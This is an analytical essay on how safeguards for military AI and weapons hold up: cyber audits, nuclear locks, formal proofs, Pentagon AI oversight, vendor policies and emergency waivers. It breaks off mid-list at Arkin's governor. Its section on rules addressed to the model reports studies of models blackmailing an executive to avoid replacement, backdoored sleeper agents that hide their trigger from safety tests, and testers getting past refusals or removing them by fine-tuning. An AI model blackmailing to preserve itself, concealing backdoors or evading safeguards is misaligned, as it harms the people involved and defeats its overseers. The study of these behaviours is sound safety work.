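The broadest public evidence about weapons comes from *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors read reports of cybersecurity tests that military teams had run on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from nine major programmes. Nearly all the major programmes that had operational testing in those years had flaws that could have let an adversary make the weapon's mission fail.

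A two-person test team got into one weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In one test, the testers worked inside the system for several weeks without anyone noticing. In another, the alarm system detected them, but its warning light was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. Testers also found that one programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment. Programme officials told the auditors that their systems were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic.

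GAO's findings are limited because it did not name the weapons or publish how many it had examined. The weapons were also all still in development, so their makers had a chance to fix the flaws before any unit received the weapons. But the testers mostly used simple tools and had limited time, and a foreign intelligence service would have neither restriction. Although the fix rate of one in 20 comes from a single case, it suggests that some flaws survived.

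Two of the results apply directly to AI. One weapon kept out remote attackers but not insiders, who had accounts and physical access. An AI assistant running under an officer's login already has an insider's account. A second system correctly gave each user only the rights needed for the job, but an ordinary user could still obtain an administrator's password and gain those rights too. Leaving weapon release off an assistant's permission list offers little protection if the assistant can acquire someone else's permissions.

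The Pentagon has improved slowly since then. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that the programmes its auditors selected were testing more during development. But three of the five contracts examined had no cybersecurity requirements when they were awarded, and Pentagon guidance warns that "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it". GAO asked the services to write guidance on including these requirements in contracts. The Army did so in 2022. The Navy said in May 2026 that it expected to finish by the end of fiscal 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to Hegseth dated 28 July, brought the issue to his personal attention.

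The Pentagon now has fewer people to look for flaws. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts at DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. DOT&E also lacked enough data to judge whether the systems that US Cyber Command uses for its operations would hold up under attack. The 2018 findings may well be out of date, but the cuts make it harder to check whether they still apply.

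### Why the nuclear record is better

A strong link only has to open for one signal and stay shut for everything else, so engineers can define a failure briefly and test for it. The part has few connections, and its design can stay the same for decades, so old test results remain valid. It also has to withstand hazards such as lightning, which is easier than stopping a hostile intelligence service that can study the switch and try again.

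Clear ownership also helps, though nuclear weapons don't strictly have one owner. The Department of Defense shares responsibility for their safety with the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design the weapons. That division probably helped, because engineers at Sandia, one of those laboratories, could keep complaining about faults that the military preferred to leave alone. A few owners, including one with the standing to object, may be better than a single owner.

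Parts of an AI-connected military system differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions:

| Part | Simple function? | Few connections? | Time for long testing? | Clear owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed switch in a drone's release circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the military |
| Gateway with a short list of permitted functions | Mostly | No, since its purpose is to connect systems | Yes, if the list rarely changes | Often shared between the networks it joins |
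| AI planning assistant | No | No, and each new data source adds one | No | No, a vendor, a cloud provider and the military each control part of it |

Time for testing is the condition that military AI is furthest from meeting. Officials at one weapon programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. The Department of War has a 30-day target for new AI models, which are a much larger change than a patch. A keyed switch avoids this problem because it stays the same when the model changes, so earlier tests of the switch remain valid.

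Nuclear forces may soon meet the conditions less well. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear policy, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI belongs throughout nuclear command and control because it will greatly improve early warning, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. This would make the warning network, whose output informs the president's decision, more complex, although the strong links inside each warhead would remain as simple as before.

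### What a proof of software guarantees

Mathematical proof could give a gateway some of the dependability of a strong link, because a proof covers every message the gateway could receive, provided its assumptions hold. Testing alone cannot provide that dependability, because a 64-bit message can take about 18 billion billion different values, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than half a million years.

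Software with a mathematical proof of correctness has a good record in practice. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed random programs to compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong translations in the mathematically proved core of one compiler, CompCert. The errors they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover.

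The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried something similar on an unmanned helicopter. Engineers rebuilt key parts of its software with proofs, then gave a team of professional attackers access to one section of the onboard computer. After six weeks, the attackers had failed to break out of that section and interfere with the flight. The test covered one aircraft and one team, but the attackers started inside the system, where several weapons in GAO's audit had been weakest.

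Formally verified systems tend to fail in the parts that the proof takes for granted. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three such systems and traced them to mistaken assumptions about the surrounding software and to errors in the specifications and in the tools that checked the proofs. Hardware can also violate a proof's assumptions. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that could let one program read another's secrets even if the software contained no mistake.

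A proof could guarantee that no input makes the planning assistant's gateway program produce a message outside the permitted list, but not that the list is right, that technicians installed the proved version, or that every route to the weapon goes through the gateway. It would not have helped with a guessed password, an alarm that everyone ignored, or 19 flaws whose fixes nobody had installed.

People who write a proof have to state their assumptions, though, which gives inspectors a list of things to check. For the Goldsboro bomb, the list would have included the assumption that only the crew could pull out the pin.

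## How well rules have held

A rule has no parts to test in advance, so the evidence about rules comes from what people did under them. Rules can fail because people neglect or disobey them, because nobody who could object can see what is happening, or because someone with the authority to change them does.

Strict rules can fail when people neglect them. In August 2007, ground crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber that was supposed to carry unarmed ones. Several people should have checked the missiles before take-off, and any one proper check would have exposed the mistake. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing. The handling rules depended on the crews' care, unlike the safety devices inside the warheads.

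### The October 2026 audit

The best public evidence on neglect of the Pentagon's AI rules comes from a report GAO issued on 14 October 2026. The report covers "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that a deputy secretary set out six basic tenets for this approach in a 2021 memo, and that a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

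GAO surveyed ten officials, each from a different part of the Pentagon, about one AI project apiece. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials thought the true number was probably higher.

| Subject | Answers from the ten officials |
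|---|---|
| Whether the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets | Four said that none did |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three didn't know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |

The answer about requirements is probably the most worrying. In military purchasing, requirements describe what a system must do, and a contractor has little reason to build anything else. If the requirements omit monitoring, for example, the finished system may not keep the records needed for it.

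The department's Responsible AI Division was also understaffed. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

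Some of this neglect began before the current administration. The DoD Inspector General found that two documents meant to define who was responsible for AI were still drafts in June 2024. But the current leadership has given staff little reason to think the tenets matter. In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (KJZZ).

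Ten projects are too few to support any estimate for the whole department. GAO didn't select them at random, and it warned against generalising from them. Even in a random sample, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Some projects were at an early stage, and an official who didn't know about monitoring may have been the wrong person to ask. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it can't measure the effect of the January 2026 strategy.

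The tenets were also guidance, so officials who ignored them were not necessarily disobeying a binding rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described them as a memo that signalled what the department wanted, "not a department instruction". The survey is therefore better evidence of what happens to voluntary principles when few people have the job of promoting them than of whether officers obey orders.

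### Use that nobody outside can see

A supplier often cannot observe how the military uses its model on a classified network, even if both sides are honest. Technicians install the model by copying its weights onto approved machines with no connection to the public internet, so it cannot send usage reports to the supplier as commercial software routinely does. The prompts may also be classified, since a question about a target can reveal the target. Only people with the right clearance and a need to know may read them, and most of the supplier's staff have neither.

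Engineers with security clearances help a company see how the military uses its model, which is one reason OpenAI negotiated for them. But an engineer who works with one headquarters may know nothing about how another uses it. The California court noted that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, which is a fairly ordinary consequence of selling to a classified customer.

The military also has trouble inspecting the models. An Air Force response to GAO's survey cited a lack of transparency about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). According to a Marine Corps response, the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The military therefore can't properly check the models on some networks where suppliers also can't check how they are used.

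The public cannot tell whether the Pentagon conducts the reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about them, a Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on the process for any particular weapon. The refusal may be justified, because confirming a review could reveal to an enemy which weapons select their own targets.

### Open weights and terms nobody can enforce

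Enforcement is harder still when a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's leading research academy, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool called ChatBIT. They trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and intended it to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions.

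Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could do little else. The researchers' prompts never passed through Meta's machines, so the company could not log them or cut off access. Cancelling the licence would not have deleted the researchers' copy of the model, and a lawsuit against the Chinese army would have been hopeless. The use became public because the researchers described it in a paper, which a military unit trying to keep such a project secret would not have published.

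The episode shows that a usage policy for open weights depends almost entirely on users' willingness to obey it. It doesn't show that Llama gave China an important military advantage, since the model was already old, the training set was small, and there was no public evidence that any unit had deployed the tool.

In practice, Meta's ban on military use had restrained law-abiding American contractors more than a foreign army. Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, could use Llama. This exception would have been pointless if the ban had not restrained at least some companies that worry about licences and lawsuits.

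### Company policies that changed

A company can fully comply with its own policy and later rewrite it. OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words in a general rewrite but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. By the end of that year it had announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve defences against drones, and in February 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified networks.

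Google's ban lasted longer. In 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, after about 4,000 employees signed a letter against its work on Project Maven, a military programme for analysing drone footage. It removed both promises in February 2025, citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Fifteen months later, Google was one of the eight companies that agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

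There were reasonable arguments for narrowing both policies, since a ban on all military use would rule out helping an army hospital with its records or finding flaws in a base's software. But outsiders who had relied on the old promises had no say in the change and no remedy. A public promise is weaker than a contract in this respect, because changing a contract requires the other party's agreement.

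Governments can also change what a rule means without changing its text. The 2021 memo used the term "Responsible AI" for oversight, testing and trustworthy systems. As GAO describes it, the January 2026 strategy included in the term a demand for models free of usage-policy constraints. An official could now claim to be following Responsible AI by removing a supplier's restriction on autonomous weapons.

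### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons is also due to change. In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst asked Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whether the department's rules were keeping pace with the growth of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing adversaries' current capabilities and recent lessons, according to The Cipher Brief.

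President Trump ordered the update on 5 June in a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, and more than ten years separated its two main versions.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, worried that a "compressed" schedule left too little time to analyse the risks to American troops (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). He warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after a friendly-fire incident or the death of civilians in a host country, and that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego (2026) also asked which staff would deal with civilian harm from autonomous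 weapons and AI decision-support systems.

An update could strengthen the rule. CSIS argues for treating a whole kill chain as a weapon system, which could bring software under review that the directive now leaves out. Annual reviews could also correct mistakes sooner. But a weapon may take several years to develop, so it could enter development under one version of the directive and reach troops two or three versions later. Each review would also give officials who find a safeguard inconvenient a scheduled chance to remove it.

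The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, although it could have finished one without releasing it. If the new version keeps the present requirements but speeds up the reviews, the change may be modest. If it turns the requirements into recommendations, the directive would have about as much force as the 2021 tenets.

### Rules addressed to the model

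The rules so far have been for people, but an operator can also give the model one by putting "never release a weapon" in the instructions it receives before each task. The surrounding program only adds this sentence to the text the model reads. The model has learned to give such instructions great weight, but nothing in the program forces its output to comply.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how much instructions help. Researchers gave models control of email at a fictional company, where the models learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. When the researchers added instructions that directly forbade using people's private lives as leverage, the rate of blackmail in one set of runs fell from 96% to 37%. The setting was contrived, and those models are now well out of date.

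Developers can go further and train a system not to misbehave, which works best when the new situation resembles the training examples. Suppose a developer trains a planning assistant on thousands of requests to "fire", "launch" or "release" until it declines them all. At one base, a contractor has built a maintenance tool in which setting valve 7 to position 1 opens a drone's release circuit. An officer asks the assistant to run through the valve settings. The request doesn't resemble the training examples, so even an assistant that had learned the rule perfectly could break it without knowing what valve 7 does.

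More disturbingly, training may hide misconduct. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. Training against examples of the misconduct taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests that lacked it. The researchers planted the fault themselves, so the experiment reveals little about how often one would arise by accident. But it does mean that good test results after such training are weak evidence of how a model will behave in situations the tests left out.

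People can also deliberately get around a model's refusals. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that in covert tests in spring 2026, GAO investigators got past the safeguards of four widely used commercial AI platforms in under 12 hours each, though they ran too few trials to draw statistical conclusions. This can be even easier for people who can retrain the model. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that retraining OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, removed much of its tendency to refuse. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it without asking its developer.

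Trained refusals are still useful. A model that declines 99 out of 100 forbidden requests prevents a lot of careless misuse, and its refusals may make an officer stop and think. But a rule for soldiers has support that a rule for a model lacks. A soldier can ask what an unclear order means and knows that breaking the rule may lead to a court martial. Soldiers also differ, so a trick that fools one may not fool another, while wording that gets past one copy of a model will probably get past the other copies too.

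### What helps a rule to hold

Some rules on weapons have held well, including the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. When states agreed to it, a Chinese company was already showing such a laser at arms fairs. The Pentagon cancelled a laser rifle programme that year, and blinding lasers have not become an ordinary weapon of war. But this ban had advantages that a rule on military AI would lack. Blinding lasers had limited military value, and their victims would have been easy to identify, whereas the damage from a strike does not show whether a machine or an officer chose the target.

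Google's earlier promise also held for a time. In October 2018 the company stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles. The rule had been public for only four months, and the employees who had demanded it were still paying attention. An internal policy can restrain a company while enough of its staff care about it, but it offers little protection once they leave or lose influence.

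A statute can also require the military to disclose more to outsiders. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's draft defence bill would write the directive's review into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. A yearly rewrite of the directive could not remove those duties, but the standard of "human judgment" would be as hard to enforce as before.

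A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 sets firmer rules for AI tools used to write military software than the 2021 tenets did for AI. People must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Teams must record which models and versions they used, and suppliers must let designated authorities audit the use of their services, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams can tell what these rules require, and an auditor can check for a missing record or approval much more easily than whether a project was "responsible". The instruction is too new for anyone to know how well teams follow it.

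Penalties work best when they reach powerful people. After the Minot flight, the Air Force disciplined dozens of people, and in June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the service's civilian head and its top general over this and another nuclear mistake. Those dismissals showed later commanders that careless handling of warheads could end a career. Leaving Responsible AI posts empty has brought no comparable penalty. The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports.

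Financial incentives can help enforce rules on companies. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue contractors who deceive the government, and successful plaintiffs keep a share of the money recovered. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements. The former employee who brought the case received $2.61 million.

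Vincent reports that a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to disclose evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions, report national security incidents within 72 hours, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was accurate and complete. An engineer at one of these companies who knew that a certification was false could then point to a specific untrue statement, which is easier to prove than general carelessness. The bill is only a proposal, and its duties would fall on suppliers, not on the officers who use their models.

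Military whistleblowers have exposed abuses that the chain of command missed or tolerated. In January 2004 Joseph Darby, an Army reservist, gave investigators photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and courts martial later convicted eleven soldiers. Darby could see that the abuse was a crime, and he had the proof on a disc. A clerk who saw an officer approve fifty AI-proposed targets in ten minutes would have a weaker case. The evidence would be in classified logs, if the system kept any, and the clerk would have to show that the officer broke a rule that doesn't specify how long an approval should take.

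## Emergency exceptions and who may invoke them

Many prohibitions include an *emergency clause*, which lets a named person set the prohibition aside in urgent circumstances. An official can sometimes use this clause to get around a prohibition without breaking it.

A military base might require an officer to approve every shot from its anti-drone laser. This rule is sensible when one unidentified drone appears, since it may belong to a farmer. But if thirty armed drones arrive within a minute, the officer has two seconds for each, and a rule written in peacetime stops the base from defending itself. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, raised nearly the same case in a March 2026 podcast. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes him asking who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones by itself while a base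 full of soldiers sleeps.

An emergency exception helps only if someone can invoke it before the danger arrives. When a new type of enemy drone appears at the front and the weapon against it faces months of review, a senior official has time to read and sign a request, but nobody can do that while thirty drones are in the air. For attacks that last seconds, the authorities have to settle the exception in advance, either by exempting a whole class of uses or by giving permission to someone on the spot.

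Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, provides for both fast and slow emergencies. It exempts supervised local defence from senior review only when the targets are objects, so the exemption would cover a defensive laser aimed at objects but not a gun that picks out attacking soldiers. For slower emergencies, the directive offers a *waiver*, a recorded decision to excuse one case or system from a rule.

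### The parts of an emergency clause

Suppose the base's commanders forbid their AI planning assistant to fire the laser but want an exception for a mass attack. Their clause has to settle six things:

1. The trigger. "Ten or more drones on the radar" is a fact that an investigator can check afterwards, while "urgent need" is an opinion.
2. The person who may invoke it, for example the senior officer on duty.
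3. The duration. The exception might end after 30 minutes unless the officer renews it.
4. The record. The laser's computer could log the radar picture, the officer's name and every shot, since nobody under attack will stop to write a report.
5. The later review, by someone who did not grant the exception and can punish misuse.
6. Any uses that no emergency can justify, such as firing at people or at crewed aircraft.

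Most of these choices have drawbacks. A precise trigger can miss a real emergency, such as an attack by nine drones that falls just short of the threshold, or a swarm that radar fails to detect, while a vague trigger covers almost anything. The officer on duty can act within seconds but has good reason to be frightened, and a distant official is calmer but slower. MeriTalk reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. That requirement would suit decisions that take days much better than those that take minutes. An automatic end matters because otherwise someone has to decide to end the exception, and few officers will want to risk switching off the protection shortly before another attack.

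### Four American waivers

Under Directive 3000.09, any one of the four officials who carry out the senior reviews of an autonomous weapon may ask the deputy secretary to waive those reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to look at the decision again.

Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". The loophole is limited, because the waiver lifts only the senior reviews. The directive still requires testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgement, but fewer senior people check that a weapon with a waiver meets these requirements.

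For years the public could not tell whether anybody had used the waiver. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon met the conditions for review or that every one that did had received a waiver. Congress has since addressed part of this problem in the defence act for fiscal 2026, whose notable provisions, according to the Institute for Law & AI, include an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy". A summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory says the measure requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The committees can therefore count the waivers, but the public may not be able to, because the notice may have a classified annex.

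The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued under President Biden, was stricter. It prohibited some uses, including any that removed people from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, it required minimum practices such as testing and human oversight. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, an agency could seek an annual waiver of those practices, for example when following them would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety. The waiver did not cover the prohibited uses.

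That framework is no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the 5 June memorandum that also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, rescinds the Biden memorandum that the framework accompanied and its "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect constitutional rights in practice. The framework's prohibitions had no waiver, but they lasted less than 20 months because a president can withdraw a predecessor's document with a signature.

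The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, went further in 2026. Its revised AI directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", according to MeriTalk. The officer must coordinate with other officials and document the technical and operational reasons, and cannot waive laws, regulations or governmentwide policy. For example, the directive still forbids staff to rely solely on AI output for an arrest, but the officer can now waive that rule unless a law or wider policy also forbids the practice. The officer also enforces the directive, with the power to approve AI uses and order the retirement of those that violate it.

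NSPM-11 has its own waiver. The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or to alter it without government approval. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, and must personally report each one in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* interprets the waiver as allowing the National Security Agency to keep using Anthropic's Mythos model.

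| | Directive 3000.09 | 2024 framework (rescinded) | Homeland Security directive | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the waiver lifts | Senior reviews of autonomous weapons | Minimum practices for high-impact AI | Any requirement, including prohibitions | The order to drop certain AI suppliers |
| Trigger | "Urgent military need" | The practices would raise risks or obstruct critical work | Technical and operational reasons | A national security need for the supplier |
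| Who grants it | Deputy secretary | Agency's chief AI officer | Department's chief AI officer | Head of the agency |
| Longest duration | No limit | One year | None reported | One year |
| Record | Notice to Congress within 30 days | Written determination | Written reasons | Written report to the White House within 30 days |
| Later review | None required | At each yearly renewal | None reported | "Enhanced oversight", undefined |
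| Outside the waiver | Testing, legal review, design for human judgement | The prohibited uses | Law, regulation, governmentwide policy | Nothing named |

The strictest time limit and reporting duty now in force apply to buying from a disfavoured company, while a waiver for an autonomous weapon has no time limit.

How often officials grant exceptions also depends on whether they must justify approvals or refusals in writing. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the delivery of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, approvers are to issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and the longer-term paperwork can follow. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. Commanders are also to weigh the risk of delay alongside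 the risk of using the equipment. These rules are reasonable for equipment that protects a base from drones, because delay can kill people too. The same rules would give a busy official a reason to approve doubtful requests for weapons that choose human targets.

### The disputed telephone call

The best-known exception of 2026 was never written down, and Anthropic and the department disagree about whether anyone offered it. Michael met Anthropic's leaders on 4 December 2025 to negotiate the company's two restrictions. In a declaration quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he said they had told him the department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception.

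Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that, according to people familiar with the administration, Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if its models could stop hypersonic missiles headed for the United States. Chief executive Dario Amodei supposedly answered that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. A defence official gave a similar account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), but described an intercontinental ballistic missile and placed the exchange at a meeting in January.

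Anthropic called the story "patently false". Its spokesman said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. Albergotti also reports that Amodei repeated to Hegseth on 24 February that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence.

Michael's podcast account is closer to Anthropic's than his declaration is. On the podcast, he said he had described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and Anthropic agreed to an exception. He then asked about a drone swarm, and the company agreed again. He objected that he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. If Anthropic agreed to these exceptions during the negotiation, nobody would have to call the company during an attack. The two accounts are compatible if the call was meant for uses that nobody had yet listed. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic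 had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

Having to telephone a vendor for approval would be a terrible emergency clause. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers about 150 kilometres in 90 seconds. In that time an officer would have to reach an executive with the right clearance, describe a secret operation over a secure line and wait for an answer. No voter or court martial could hold that executive to account for the result. The Pentagon was right to reject any such arrangement, whoever proposed it.

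However, the call could not have determined whether the missile got through, because Anthropic could not switch a deployed model on or off. A commander who used Claude without calling would at worst have breached a contract. A refusal trained into the model would have been a more serious obstacle, and no executive could have removed it over the phone.

Michael's complaint about lists is stronger. A Pentagon official made the same point to Albergotti: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." But a contract can exempt a whole category instead of listing scenarios one at a time. An exemption for defence against incoming objects, for example, would cover the missile, the drone swarm and the laser at the sleeping base.

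### Why an override has to come first

A commander can waive a rule with a spoken order, but an exception to a technical barrier requires an *override*, a means of opening the barrier that must be built in before the emergency. Anyone who gets hold of the override could then use it even when there is no emergency. The command that opens the barrier also needs a separate path, because if it travels over the AI assistant's network, the assistant may be able to send it.

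Nuclear planners have worked on this problem the longest. If only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting the communication lines. President Dwight Eisenhower therefore delegated authority in advance. An authorisation from 1957 and instructions from 1959 allowed certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they had no time or no means to reach the president. Records published decades later by the National Security Archive show that Eisenhower worried about misuse. The commanders' authority lasted only until they could contact the president, and they had to guard against acting on an accident or false information.

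Relying on lost communications as a trigger was still dangerous, because a telephone line can fail for reasons unrelated to an attack. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President John F. Kennedy that a commander facing a substantial Soviet attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if communications failed at either end.

Secrecy made mistakes in the clause harder to find, because almost nobody outside a small circle could have pointed them out. By 1968 the standing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The instructions applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, or if one of the two countries had nothing to do with it. President Lyndon Johnson approved a change that October, after his advisers called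 the old plan dangerous.

Delegation also has no natural stopping point. In ChinaTalk, host Jordan Schneider asks whether, once a strike has killed the president and the first successors, the authority should pass to a 50-year-old in Nebraska or a 35-year-old in West Germany.

### Minuteman codes and British submarines

A commander with authority but no code cannot fire a locked weapon. Once engineers began to fit locks, planners who wanted commanders to be able to use delegated authority had to give them the codes too, or leave the weapons unlocked.

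Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros until 1977, and that launch crews had a checklist step to confirm that the dials showed only zeros. He said its generals feared a delay in a real war more than an unauthorised launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. No public document settles the matter. Even if Blair was right, one rogue officer could not have launched a missile, because a launch needed the cooperation of several officers and normally of two control centres.

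The claim matters here because such an override would have been very hard to detect. The lock would have been installed and working, so an inspector who checked only the hardware would have found nothing wrong.

Britain openly and deliberately leaves its missile submarines able to launch without a code from shore, though their crews have orders to fire only on an authenticated instruction from the prime minister. It does so because a surprise attack could destroy London and the naval headquarters, and missiles that needed a code from either would then be useless. In the 1960s the Royal Navy also resisted code locks because they implied that its senior officers might disobey orders.

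Each submarine carries a safe containing a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens if the British state appears to have been destroyed. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the captain's checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. In the letter, the prime minister reportedly instructs the captain to retaliate, hold fire, use personal judgement or join an allied navy. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

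This arrangement avoids the delay that worried American generals, but no technical barrier would stop a crew that agreed among themselves to fire. A launch requires several people, which provides some protection. The United States accepted the same risk on its missile submarines until a 1994 review called for coded controls on them by 1997.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system passed launch authority to a bunker crew only if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and the links to the high command had failed. According to the journalist David Hoffman in *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders first had to switch the system on during a crisis, and the crew consisted of three duty officers. The officers could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet forces tested such a rocket in November 1984.

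The designers had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on the system, argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, confident that a real attack would still be answered, instead of having only minutes to launch before the missiles might land.

Yarynich's argument is good, but it relies on the sensors and on three officers with little else to go by. If the sensors were wrong while the links were down, the officers could doubt the readings but not check them. An AI system that interpreted those sensors would be powerful even without access to the missiles, because its report that the conditions had been met would give launch authority to officers who could not verify it.

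### Arkin's governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an override for a robot's own rules. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he proposed an "ethical governor", a program that sits between a robot's planning software and its weapon. It works roughly like this:

1. The planning software proposes to fire at a target.
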